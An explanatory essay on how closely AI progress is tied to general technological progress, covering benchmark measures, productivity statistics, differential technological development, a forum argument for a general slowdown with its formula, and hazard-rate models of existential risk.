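# AI progress and general technological progress: how closely they are linked and whether they can be separated

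## What the question asks and why it matters

AI progress means that AI systems can do more, or can do the same things at lower cost. General technological progress is improvement in all other technologies, from drugs and batteries to machine tools, and in the science behind them. The two are clearly connected. AI companies train their models on chips that the semiconductor industry took decades to develop, and researchers in many other fields now use those models in their work. It is much less clear how strongly each affects the other, or whether anyone could speed up or slow down one without affecting the other.

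The answer matters most to people who think AI development is dangerous. Many of them still welcome economic growth and scientific progress, but both also help AI researchers. *How bad would AI progress need to be for us to think…*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that if AI were harmful enough, slowing technology in general would do more good than harm, and that it is not obvious the world is below that threshold. The poster soon granted that this threshold argument assumes AI research will continue and the two kinds of progress move together. If delaying the rest of technology by a year would delay AI by only a week, a general slowdown would sacrifice progress on vaccines and cheap energy while barely slowing AI. The argument would at least be worth considering if the same slowdown delayed AI by most of a year.

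In both definitions, "progress" means more knowledge and better tools, which is not the same as people being better off. *We can prevent progress*, another LessWrong post, objects to treating the two as the same, because doing so makes anyone who opposes a particular technology seem to oppose improvement itself.

### Measuring AI progress

Researchers usually track AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark is a poor guide over long periods, since weak models score near zero on a hard one and strong models soon get nearly everything right on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching 38 benchmarks together. They supposed that each model has a single capability C, that each benchmark has a single difficulty D, and that

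score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark climb as capability rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. They then searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 known scores from 179 models. The result puts an old model and a new one on the same scale even if nobody ever ran both on the same test.

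The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to data that its makers keep up to date. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so the makers fix the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. Models without that ability have gained 6 points a year.

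The research organisation METR uses a measure that is easier to picture. It times human experts on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this "time horizon" has doubled about every 196 days. The measure is now reaching its limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks that long.

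Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no model really has a single capability. Claude models did better than the researchers' formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Even so, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the Epoch index with an index built from different benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. A single number is therefore a good guide to which general-purpose language model is ahead, but not to what AI can do in a particular field. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and the index excludes specialised programs such as those that predict protein shapes or steer cars.

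Progress looks different again when measured by cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiles what it cost to run models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. That rise occurred because the best models grew larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores improved only about half as fast once the researchers held spending fixed.

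Greater efficiency also cannot always make up for a lack of capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as its output per unit of computing on tasks it can already do. Standard growth models treat the two as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible.

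### Measuring everything else

Economists usually use total factor productivity as a proxy for the level of technology. It is an index of business output divided by a combined index of the labour and capital used to produce it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), US private businesses outside farming increased output by 2.6% in 2025 while using 1.7% more labour and capital, so their productivity grew by 0.8% (the figures are rounded).

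That remainder includes more than technology. The notes to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), an online copy of the same series, list efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources alongside technological change. If workers leave badly run firms for well-run ones, productivity rises without any new invention. The figure also includes whatever AI contributes to business output, so it and an AI index cannot be treated as measures of two separate things.

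*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts about five million US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimates how fast each one improves. Only a few technologies have direct records of performance, so the researchers took 30 with good records and worked out how the speed of improvement related to the position of each technology's patents in the citation network. Technologies with more central patents improved faster. The researchers then used this relationship to estimate rates for the rest. The average is 19% a year, but more than 60% of the technologies improve by less than 12.5%. The estimates are 42.6% for semiconductor devices, 7.1% for pharmaceuticals, and 6.5% for oil and gas drilling. The lowest is 1.9%, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, and the highest is 228.8%, for software for managing client-server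 networks. The highest estimates are the least reliable, because software is one of the fields in which the researchers say hardly anyone has measured performance over time.

Prices show a similar pattern, and measuring them doesn't depend on citations. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost records for 53 technologies. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. Electricity from new American nuclear plants has become two or three times more expensive since the 1950s. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. All three supply energy, and much the same science was available to them over overlapping decades.

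The data show that steady exponential improvement is common, but rapid exponential improvement is mostly confined to computing and related technologies. Bill Gates was therefore partly right when he said that exponential improvement is rare and that people have been "spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model" (quoted in Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013).

Some writers nonetheless treat technology as a single thing with a single rate of progress. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the views of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds that each technology speeds up and then levels off, while technology as a whole keeps accelerating as new inventions take over from old ones. Testing this would require a common unit for progress in technologies as different as solar panels and antibiotics. The closest measure is total factor productivity, which grows by roughly one per cent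 a year. Anyone who proposes to slow "technology in general" has the same difficulty, and has to say which technologies they mean and how to weight them.

### Four links

AI and other technologies could affect each other's pace in four ways.

AI uses the products of other technologies, most obviously chips. Epoch AI estimates that chips have provided about 49% more computing power for the same money each year since 2023, which lets an AI company train a larger model on the same budget.

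Other fields use AI. A biologist can have an AI program predict a protein's shape in minutes, which may save months of X-ray work. If AI proves this useful nearly everywhere, it will be what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that most industries use and that leads to further inventions in them. Electricity is the standard example. It replaced steam engines in existing factories and also led to the refrigerator and cheap aluminium.

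AI and other technologies also share causes, such as wealth, education and basic science. A country that teaches more of its people mathematics will end up with more AI researchers and more aircraft engineers. The two fields will then advance together even though neither has helped the other, and a government that held back aircraft design would not slow AI.

Finally, AI and other technologies compete for money, electricity, chips and researchers. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, which Epoch AI compares with the needs of a million American homes, and a power company cannot sell the same gigawatt to an aluminium smelter. Through this link, more progress in AI means less in other fields, and vice versa. If a government made work in other fields less rewarding, some of the engineers and investors who left might well go into AI. A general slowdown could therefore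 speed up AI, which supporters of the slowdown most want to delay.

### Moving together, causing, and steering

People who ask whether AI progress and general technological progress are linked may be asking whether the two speed up and slow down at the same times, whether one causes the other, or whether a policy could change the pace of one without changing the other's. Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the others.

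It is easy to find two technologies that have improved together, but this proves little about whether they are linked. Farmer and Lafond treat the price of each technology as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the price changes each year by a constant amount plus noise. Two prices that both drift downward will correlate strongly even if nothing connects them. It is more useful to compare departures from trend, for instance by checking whether AI sped up in the years when other fields did. Even when two technologies are linked, the link may not be the obvious one. Hard drives and transistors both improved exponentially, and they are linked because computers need both, though their physics has little in common.

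Other technology causes AI progress to the extent that AI would have developed differently without it. We can measure this by the pass-through, which is how many years sooner AI would have come if the rest of technology had arrived a year earlier. The pass-through is one if AI would also have come a year earlier, and zero if AI does not depend on other technology at all. It need not be the same for every field, since a year's delay in chipmaking would surely hold AI back but a year's delay in hair removal would not.

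Even a high pass-through does not settle whether policy can decouple AI progress from general technological progress, meaning that one can speed up or slow down without the other following in proportion. A government may be able to decouple them despite strong causal links, by acting on AI research itself or on some input that AI needs more than other fields do. Two fields can also slow together without affecting each other. If both draw on the same universities, a cut to university budgets will slow both.

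### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea of steering technologies separately "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and would make a lot of money, and for something like a self-replicating weapon a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

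The forum summary *Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's sharper 2014 version of the underlying assumption, the "technological completion conjecture". Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide unless research effectively stops. The order in which those capabilities arrive still matters, because a vaccine does more good if it arrives before the weapon it protects against.

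The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) compares bans to door locks, which are worth having although they will not stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, largely by making them expensive. Monopolies can also make a technology easier to restrict. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the most advanced machines that print circuits onto chips, and since 2018 the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to control a single input, but chips from these machines also go into phones and ordinary computers, so the restriction affects more than AI.

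Nielsen's more serious worry is that nobody can reliably tell which technologies belong on which list. A missile shield looks defensive, but it also lets a country strike first with less fear of retaliation. Bostrom's own 2002 paper is another example. It listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up, on the grounds that it would help with other dangers and make progress in nanotechnology much faster. Few people who worry about AI would put it on that list today.

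Differential development is possible only if some technologies can be sped up or slowed down separately from others. If they can't, people can change only the overall pace of progress, and it is not obvious that doing so achieves anything. The AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined instantly replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. By the same reasoning, slowing everything would only delay the same events, including dangerous AI, unless people used the extra time for something that did not slow down with the rest.

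## The threshold argument and the conditions it needs

The threshold argument comes from a LessWrong post about people who fear that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster but welcome the growth and science that help AI researchers. As an example of this fear, the poster cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who called work on AI capabilities "the most destructive job per unit of effort that you could possibly have".

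The poster concluded that "there has to be some threshold of harm" beyond which slowing all technology would be worth it. If what AI researchers build could kill everyone, it matters little that they are a tiny minority. The poster had first thought that the benefits of progress surely outweighed the help it gave these researchers, and that nobody could tell almost everyone on Earth to accept slower growth and worse medicine because of that help.

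Another user answered that no threshold has to exist, and described two possible worlds without one. In the first, people agree not to research AI and can enforce the agreement, so the risk from AI stays at zero however far other technology advances. In the second, general progress makes people more sensible as well as richer, so such an agreement becomes more likely as technology improves. In that world, humanity might now be near the worst point, clever enough to build destructive AI but not yet clever enough to agree not to. The more dangerous AI was, the more reason there would be to speed up other technology.

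The poster accepted this, so the argument came to depend on continued AI research and on a correlation between technological progress and AI progress. The poster added that there might be other unnoticed assumptions, but that the correlation still seemed very likely.

A third user thought a general slowdown would be good for anyone who values the survival of the species as well as the lives of people now living. But the user saw little hope of getting one, because the public correctly believes that growth makes life better, so laws to slow it would be unpopular. The user knew of two policies that already had wide support and would slow progress without most of their supporters realising it, but declined to name them in public and thought there were better things to work on. The poster replied that people could at least stop promoting growth.

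### The argument as a formula

Let B be the benefit of bringing general technology forward by a year, leaving aside its effect on AI. Let e be the pass-through, the number of years by which AI then arrives earlier, and let H be the harm done for each year that AI arrives earlier. Then

net value of bringing technology forward by a year = B − eH

Slowing technology by a year has the opposite effect: it costs B and avoids harm of eH. The two are equal when H reaches the threshold

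H* = B / e

Setting B at 1 means that one unit of harm cancels the benefit of one year of general progress. If e is 0.5, the threshold is 2, so a general slowdown is worthwhile only if AI arriving a year early does more than twice as much harm as a year of general progress does good. If e is 0.1, the threshold rises to 10. If e is zero, there is no threshold, because no amount of harm from AI would make a general slowdown worthwhile. This is true in the world with an enforced agreement, although the agreement would have to tighten over time as secret AI research became cheaper. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for chips, a given sum buys ten times as much computing power after about six years.

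H* is also the benefit people lose when a general slowdown delays AI by one year. Such a slowdown has to delay all technology by 1/e years, which is two years if e is 0.5 and ten years if e is 0.1. People would get vaccines, batteries and other technologies that much later, and the total loss is B/e, the same expression as before.

H is a net figure, because AI that arrives earlier also brings its benefits earlier. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases and thinks a catastrophe unlikely may put H below zero, and then there is no trade-off. The formula also holds only for modest changes. Stopping progress for thirty years might make a society poorer and more quarrelsome in ways we would not predict from thirty separate one-year delays. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord questions whether bringing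 all progress forward is good, but says this does not undermine the case for progress over stagnation.

### When progress also helps people prepare

General progress may help the people trying to make AI safe as well as the people building it. Better computers and better mathematics are useful to both, and a richer country can more easily afford competent regulators. Let s be the number of years by which a year of general progress brings forward this preparation. What then matters is how much preparation time people lose on balance, so e − s takes the place of e:

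net value = B − (e − s)H

where H is now the harm of losing a year of preparation. Suppose again that B is 1 and e is 0.5. If s is 0.3, people lose a fifth of a year, and the threshold rises from 2 to 5. If s is 0.5, they lose nothing and the threshold disappears.

If s is 0.7, then e − s is −0.2 and the net value is 1 + 0.2H. Dividing B by −0.2 gives a threshold of −5, but harm is positive, so no amount of it makes speeding technology up a bad idea. Larger values of H make speeding up more valuable. With H at 10, bringing technology forward by a year is worth 3, compared with 1 if AI were harmless. This is the second world in the LessWrong answer, where progress improves people's ability to avoid dangerous AI faster than their ability to build it.

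In Paul Christiano's imagined jump from 1800 to 1900, e and s are both 1, so nobody is better or worse prepared.

Much therefore depends on s, and there are plausible arguments on both sides. Mowshowitz is alarmed about AI but favours faster progress in nearly everything else. He expects people in a prosperous society, with more to hope for and more slack in their lives, to make better decisions about AI and feel less pressure to stake everything on it. Bostrom has made a related point about medicine. Many people want powerful AI soon because they hope it will save them from dying of old age. If ordinary medicine were going to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait fifty years for AI at about the risk of death they now face in less than ten, so general progress would have made it much easier to be patient.

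However, early preparation may lose value before it is needed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how to time a pause in AI development, and the value of the pause depends on how quickly safety knowledge grows during it. In one version of the model, that knowledge loses half its value each time AI capability rises by one unit. If real safety research loses value this way, work that general progress brings forward will be partly obsolete by the time it is needed, and s will be smaller than a simple count of years suggests.

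Replacing e with e − s also assumes that a year of extra preparation exactly makes up for AI arriving a year earlier. That is reasonable if the danger is a single event that people are either ready for or not, but less so if AI does harm every year it is in use. If AI helps fraudsters, for example, its arriving a year earlier adds a year of that fraud, even if the police are better equipped.

### Why correlation is not enough

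The poster's second assumption is that technological progress correlates with AI progress. This is too weak to support the conclusion, because fields that share a cause can advance together even if slowing one would not delay the other. The pass-through therefore has to measure how a particular policy would affect AI. A single figure for "technology" is an average over very different fields.

Averaging matters more than it may seem. The example below uses invented numbers and divides technology into a part that AI depends on heavily and a part that it hardly depends on.

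| Technology | B | e | Threshold (B/e) | Gain from slowing it by a year if H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1.15 |
| Everything else | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | −0.65 |
| All technology | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |

With H at 3, the harm is above the threshold for technology as a whole, so slowing everything is better than doing nothing. But slowing only chips and electricity is more than twice as good. Slowing everything becomes the best choice only when H passes 16, the threshold for the part that matters least to AI. The threshold in the poster's argument is the much lower one at which a general slowdown becomes better than no slowdown.

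The example assumes that the parts can move separately, but they can't do so completely, since hospitals need electricity and drug companies need chips. Still, Ord's Forethought essay makes the same point without numbers: if advancing all progress would be bad, and advancing some parts of it would be good, then advancing the remaining parts is probably even worse than advancing the whole. Ord considers this result uncomfortable for enthusiasts of progress. It may mean that people should promote moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delay technology, science and economic growth. It is also a problem for the threshold argument, because once someone has identified the harmful parts, there is little reason to slow the others.

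### How harmful AI could be

A threshold can exist but be out of reach. If the harm is a greater chance of catastrophe, then H equals the increase in that chance from losing a year, multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. The increase cannot be larger than the total risk.

If we count only people now alive, and a year of general progress makes life 1% better, then bringing technology forward by a year improves each of their remaining years by 1%. Losing all those years would therefore be about 100 times as bad as losing the year of progress. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%, H can be at most 20, which would require one more year of preparation to remove the risk entirely. With a pass-through of 0.04 the threshold is 25, which H cannot reach on these assumptions. With a pass-through of 0.1 the threshold is 10, so a year's delay would have to cut the risk from 20% to 10%, which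 seems like a lot to expect of one year. If the year cut the risk by one percentage point, H would be 1, and a general slowdown would break even only if it delayed AI by as much as everything else.

Counting future generations changes the result. If humanity will end on a fixed date whatever anyone does, Ord points out that bringing all progress forward by a year means giving up a year at today's quality of life for an extra year at the final quality. B is therefore worth at most one year at the final quality, however good that is. A catastrophe could eliminate every such year. If there would otherwise be a million of them and the pass-through is 0.1, a slowdown is worthwhile when each year's delay to AI lowers the risk by more than one in 100,000.

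Two people who agree about the danger of AI and about how far it depends on other technology can therefore still be on opposite sides of the threshold because they disagree about how much future people count. The third LessWrong user was right to make the case for a slowdown conditional on caring about the species. The next section covers hazard models, which account more carefully for the possibility that progress changes how long humanity lasts.

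### If AI can be slowed more cheaply

H* is the loss from delaying AI by a year through a general slowdown, so it should be compared with the loss from other ways of achieving the same delay. Suppose the pass-through is 0.1, so that the general slowdown loses 10, and that some restriction aimed at AI would achieve the same delay with a loss of 4. If H is 6, the restriction is worthwhile and the general slowdown is not. If H is 15, both are better than doing nothing, but choosing the general slowdown would be perverse because it loses 6 more for the same delay. A general slowdown is worth considering only when people have used up the options with smaller losses and the remaining harm is still above the threshold.

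*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists more than ten ways to slow AI, including moving researchers and investment from risky projects to safer ones, restricting the production and sale of computing hardware, and persuading laboratories to publish less of what helps their rivals. It also names valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. For example, American regulators did not allow human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. That decision was badly misjudged, but it is hard to see how it slowed aviation or computing. A later section discusses whether similar restrictions would work for AI.

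Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as if it were unlimited, so they count a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all. The same habit can distort the threshold argument if people assume the pass-through is one whenever general progress gives AI researchers any help.

A targeted slowdown also has drawbacks, and the largest may be the loss of what AI would have contributed to other fields. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this loss would be small if the AI to be slowed were chosen carefully. To the commenter, the danger seemed to come from large language models, while the hoped-for advances in medicine, robotics and self-driving cars mostly came from other kinds of system, so slowing language models need not delay those advances. The commenter admitted that a language model might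 some day automate medical research. This exception matters more now than it did when the comparison was with GPT-4, because researchers in many fields now use general-purpose language models in their work. Specialised systems are not always safe either. Another worry raised in the same discussion was that a model as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language could threaten civilisation by itself.

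A comment on *We can prevent progress* gives more reasons to expect that restraining AI would be difficult. The risk from AI has little political salience and there is no scientific consensus about it, any policy that prevented superintelligence would probably have massive and concrete economic costs, and countries would have to coordinate quickly. According to the commenter, none of the technologies that the post lists as successfully restrained had all of these problems. This is a good reason not to assume that AI can be restrained because human cloning was. But it doesn't support a general slowdown instead, which would cost even more and require the same countries to agree to restrain far more than AI.

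### Whether "technology" is one thing

The threshold argument assigns all technology a single benefit and a single pass-through. One advocate of pausing AI calls this way of thinking about technology a bucket error, which means treating separate things as one. In the standard example, a little girl who wants to be a writer refuses to admit that she has misspelled a word, because she believes writers can spell. Ploughs, computer viruses, glucose monitors and nerve gas are all technology, but what they have in common is almost no help in predicting whether the next technology will do good. The world has restricted chemical weapons without any obvious loss to the rest of civilisation. Someone who wants to predict what advanced AI will do could just as well classify it as a weapon or an alien mind, and would do better to think about AI itself.

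The advocate was mainly criticising people who infer that AI will be good because technology usually has been. The same criticism applies equally to anyone who infers that glucose monitors should be delayed because AI is dangerous.

Critics of the complaint replied that a default in favour of technology is not an error if people are prepared to override it. Most people follow the rule that lying is bad even though they know some lies are justified, because the rule is usually right and following it means they need strong reasons to make an exception. Another critic argued that nobody can yet test an AI of the kind people fear, so the only honest guide is the broad record of technology, which is good. Narrower categories such as "self-replicating weapon", on this view, contain few examples, and choosing one assumes what the advocate needs to prove. But the broad record contains hardly any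 technologies that could have ended civilization, which weakens this argument. Others in the discussion thought AI would most likely turn out very well but still found a 10% chance of catastrophe far too high, given how hard it would be to reverse course.

The default has a good deal of historical support. In Asterisk's *The EA-Progress Studies War Is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, a speaker from the progress studies movement, which studies how to bring about more scientific and economic progress, says that nothing has saved more lives than science, technology and growth. The speaker prefers to let many people try things and see what works in the market, arguing that experts are poor at choosing in advance. The speaker also thinks effective altruists, who try to work out where effort does the most good, dwell too much on what could go wrong. This is a strong argument that B is positive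 and that planners will struggle to sort technologies into good and bad, but it has no bearing on the pass-through.

The historical record is also less uniform than the default implies. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* surveys major technological changes and finds that their net effect was often plausibly negative at first and became positive only later. Vaccines, sanitation and infection control were good from the start, and refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles arguably were too. B is therefore largest for a recognisable group of technologies, several of them medical, and it is hard to see why delaying sewers or washing machines would delay AI much.

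Some supporters of progress accept all this in principle but think it is useless in practice. They think politics can only move toward more restriction or less restriction overall, so every argument for caution about AI also makes it harder to build houses and power stations. The pandemic gives them some support, since much of the public debate was about whether to have more restrictions or fewer. But even then, the advice on masks and meeting outdoors became more sensible over time, and countries have slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without slowing everything else.

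If AI progress could not be separated from general technological progress, nobody could slow AI alone, and the threshold argument would become a practical question instead of a theoretical one. Those who want faster progress would then have to believe that AI's harm is below the threshold, or that progress helps people prepare for AI at least as fast as it brings AI closer.

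## Theoretical models of faster progress and catastrophe

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about the dangers of AI, argued that slower economic growth would probably be good. He expected a race between "friendly" AI, whose goals would reliably be good for people, and "unfriendly" AI, whose goals would not, and he thought faster growth helped unfriendly AI. He still thought growth would be excellent in a future of steady, ordinary technological progress.

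Yudkowsky argued that a richer world would reach unfriendly AI after fewer years of consecutive thought about safety, because it could put more researchers and computers to work at once. Unfriendly AI could be assembled from pieces that separate teams develop at the same time, and it would gain more than friendly AI from raw computing power. Friendly AI seemed to need a deep mathematical theory in which each insight builds on the one before, so adding mathematicians would help less. He said he would rather unfriendly AI were due in 2055 than in 2035. He asked whether a well-meaning person should take opportunities to speed up growth or pass them up, but he did not propose sabotaging the economy.

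Paul Christiano replied that speeding everything up equally is neutral, so only differences in how much things speed up matter. Most things people do on purpose, including education, science and government, speed up with the economy, while ageing and natural disasters don't. Wars and accidents speed up partially, because only some of their causes do. If growth doubled the speed of technological progress but raised the number of wars per year by only half, people would fight a quarter fewer wars before reaching any given technology, including AI. Christiano thought this general tendency favoured growth, and gave the particular chain of claims in Yudkowsky's argument less than a 1% chance of being true.

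Yudkowsky answered that even a moon landing looks impossible if you list enough supposed preconditions and ignore the other ways of getting there. He asked for a concrete case in which growth helps. Christiano imagined somebody deciding whether to run a risky AI and correctly choosing to wait because of better education and public debate. Yudkowsky objected that this person would face the decision at the same level of scientific development either way, but after less serial thought if growth had been faster. Much of the disagreement came from Yudkowsky's expectation that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it outpaced the rest of the world. Christiano thought this unlikely, and expected education and good government to help even if it happened.

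Katja Grace granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought economic growth would make research less parallel, where he thought it would make it more so. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have shared, without retiring halfway and handing over to a beginner. Growth can also give researchers more hours to think, as a self-driving car would. Grace acknowledged that this argument fails if growth speeds up everything except thinking. That exception seems important, since a mathematician in 2013 had far better tools than one in 1913 but probably did not think much faster.

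Yudkowsky was right that AI would gain enormously from computing power, but safety research gains from it too, because much of that research now consists of experiments on working models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats safety research as one of three uses of a company's chips, alongside building stronger models and serving customers. It also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. The dispute could not be settled in 2013 because nobody had measured how much growth speeds up AI development and safety research.

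### Whether the end date moves

In 2014 Christiano argued more generally that the direction of progress matters about ten times as much as its speed. He accepted the usual argument for progress when it concerns people living in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred. But growth has to stop eventually. The economist Robin Hanson had calculated that if the economy grew at 1% of its present rate for 1% of the Sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10^140 times as much as modern society. The date when growth stops therefore matters little to people in the distant future, but a catastrophe before then would prevent them from existing.

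Christiano also separated the effects of being rich from the effects of getting rich quickly. A rich society may cope better with an engineered virus. But if the virus becomes possible at a certain level of technology, people will be about equally rich at that point whether they took fifty years to reach it or a hundred.

A commenter objected that the timing of some dangers, such as asteroid impacts, does not depend on human progress, so it is better to be more advanced when they arrive. Christiano put the chance of such events below 0.01% a year. The commenter replied that even this adds up to about 10% over a thousand years. However, being a year further ahead helps only if that year of progress makes the difference between coping and not coping. The commenter's stronger objection was that people know how to speed up progress, but nobody has shown that they can reliably change its direction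 for the better. Christiano guessed that social science helps on balance and natural science does the reverse, but this guess is weak support for a policy.

Toby Ord's Forethought essay shows that the value of faster progress depends heavily on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. Suppose quality of life is 1 this year and rises by 1 each year for a century, after which humanity dies out. The total is 5,050. If the end date is fixed, bringing all progress forward by a year replaces the year at 1 with a year at 101, and the total rises to 5,150. If the end also comes a year earlier, nothing replaces the year at 1, and the total falls to 5,049.

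An asteroid or the death of the Sun would end humanity at a fixed date. The date would depend on progress if people invented something that soon destroyed them, or used up their resources. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. He thinks economists have overlooked the question because they usually assume that progress continues forever, so bringing it forward always adds more future to enjoy. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which each year borrows from the next and the debt never falls due. Economists who discount the future can also miss the problem, because they give little weight to losing the last year.

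### Less time in danger

Most real dangers fit neither of Ord's cases exactly. Nuclear weapons, for example, create some chance of disaster every year that they exist, rather than causing one as soon as they are invented or on a fixed date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model this kind of danger, which Bostrom called state risk, in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

They let a single number, A, stand for the level of technology. The hazard rate, h(A), is the probability per year of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, given that none has happened yet. It may rise or fall as technology advances. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of surviving one year is exp(−h), and the chance of surviving t years is exp(−ht). If it changes, we add up the hazard over time:

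survival = exp(−X), where X = ∫ h(A) dt

To see what speed does, count by technology instead of by year. If v(A) is the speed of progress at level A, then society spends dA/v(A) years crossing a small step dA. Therefore

X = ∫ h(A) / v(A) dA

Speed appears only in the denominator, so faster progress reduces X. Suppose the world has to pass through a range of technology levels at which the hazard is 1% a year. If this takes 50 years, X is 0.5 and the chance of survival is about 61%. Doubling the speed of progress cuts the time to 25 years and X to 0.25, which raises the chance of survival to about 78%.

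This remains true even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. Without a burst of progress, people would still pass through the same dangerous levels eventually, and would spend longer at each. People living through a burst might reasonably blame it, because they would see the hazard rate climb faster.

A temporary burst makes no difference if the hazard never falls towards zero, because X is then infinite and catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Faster progress can't make this worse, and a permanent speed-up may make survival possible. Permanent stagnation is fatal in the long run, because any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. At 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is 37%, and the chance of lasting ten thousand is about one in 22,000. Returning to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that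 people would mostly have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation of the past century again.

This result is compatible with Ord's. Let h be the hazard in the next year, and let V be the value of everything after that year, measured in years at today's quality of life. Skipping the next year of progress gives up one year of life and avoids one year of hazard, so the net gain is hV − 1. With a hazard of 0.1%, skipping the year is worthwhile if V is more than 1,000. When Ord's end date moves with progress, all the danger lies in a later invention, so h is zero for the skipped year and people only lose a year of life.

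### Danger from the act of invention

The hazard may come from developing new technology more than from living with it. A laboratory might release a virus while making it, or engineers might lose control of an AI as soon as they switch it on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. They represent it by making the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, written here as z:

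hazard per year ∝ v^z

Crossing a given stretch takes time proportional to 1/v, so the total risk over that stretch is proportional to v^(z−1). Going faster therefore lowers the total risk if z is below 1 and raises it if z is above 1. The table shows the effect of doubling the speed in the earlier example of a 50-year crossing.

| z | Hazard per year | Time taken | X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
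| 0 (state risk only) | unchanged | halves | 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | halves | 0.35 | 70% |
| 1 | × 2 | halves | 0.50 | 61% |
| 2 | × 4 | halves | 1.00 | 37% |

When z is 1, each invention is like a turn at Russian roulette. Inventing faster brings any catastrophe forward but doesn't change the chance of surviving a given number of inventions. The economist Charles Jones has modelled both AI and risky technology in general this way. People can still lower the risk by stopping altogether, so stopping may be safe even though slowing down doesn't help. When z is below 1, running several experiments at once is less dangerous than running them one after another, so moving faster still reduces the total risk. When z is above 1, running them together is more dangerous, so slowing down reduces the total risk.

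One reason to expect z to be above 1 is that people need time to notice what has gone wrong. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes from time passing at a given scale. Some side effects appear only after years of use, however many people use the product. In the paper's model, a company can't undo what it has deployed, and it either escapes some of the harm or takes more than its share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company is learning or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the technology may advance in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. This is a good argument for some speed limit on a risky technology, but it doesn't establish how high the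 limit should be, and a cap on one technology is quite different from a cap on all of them.

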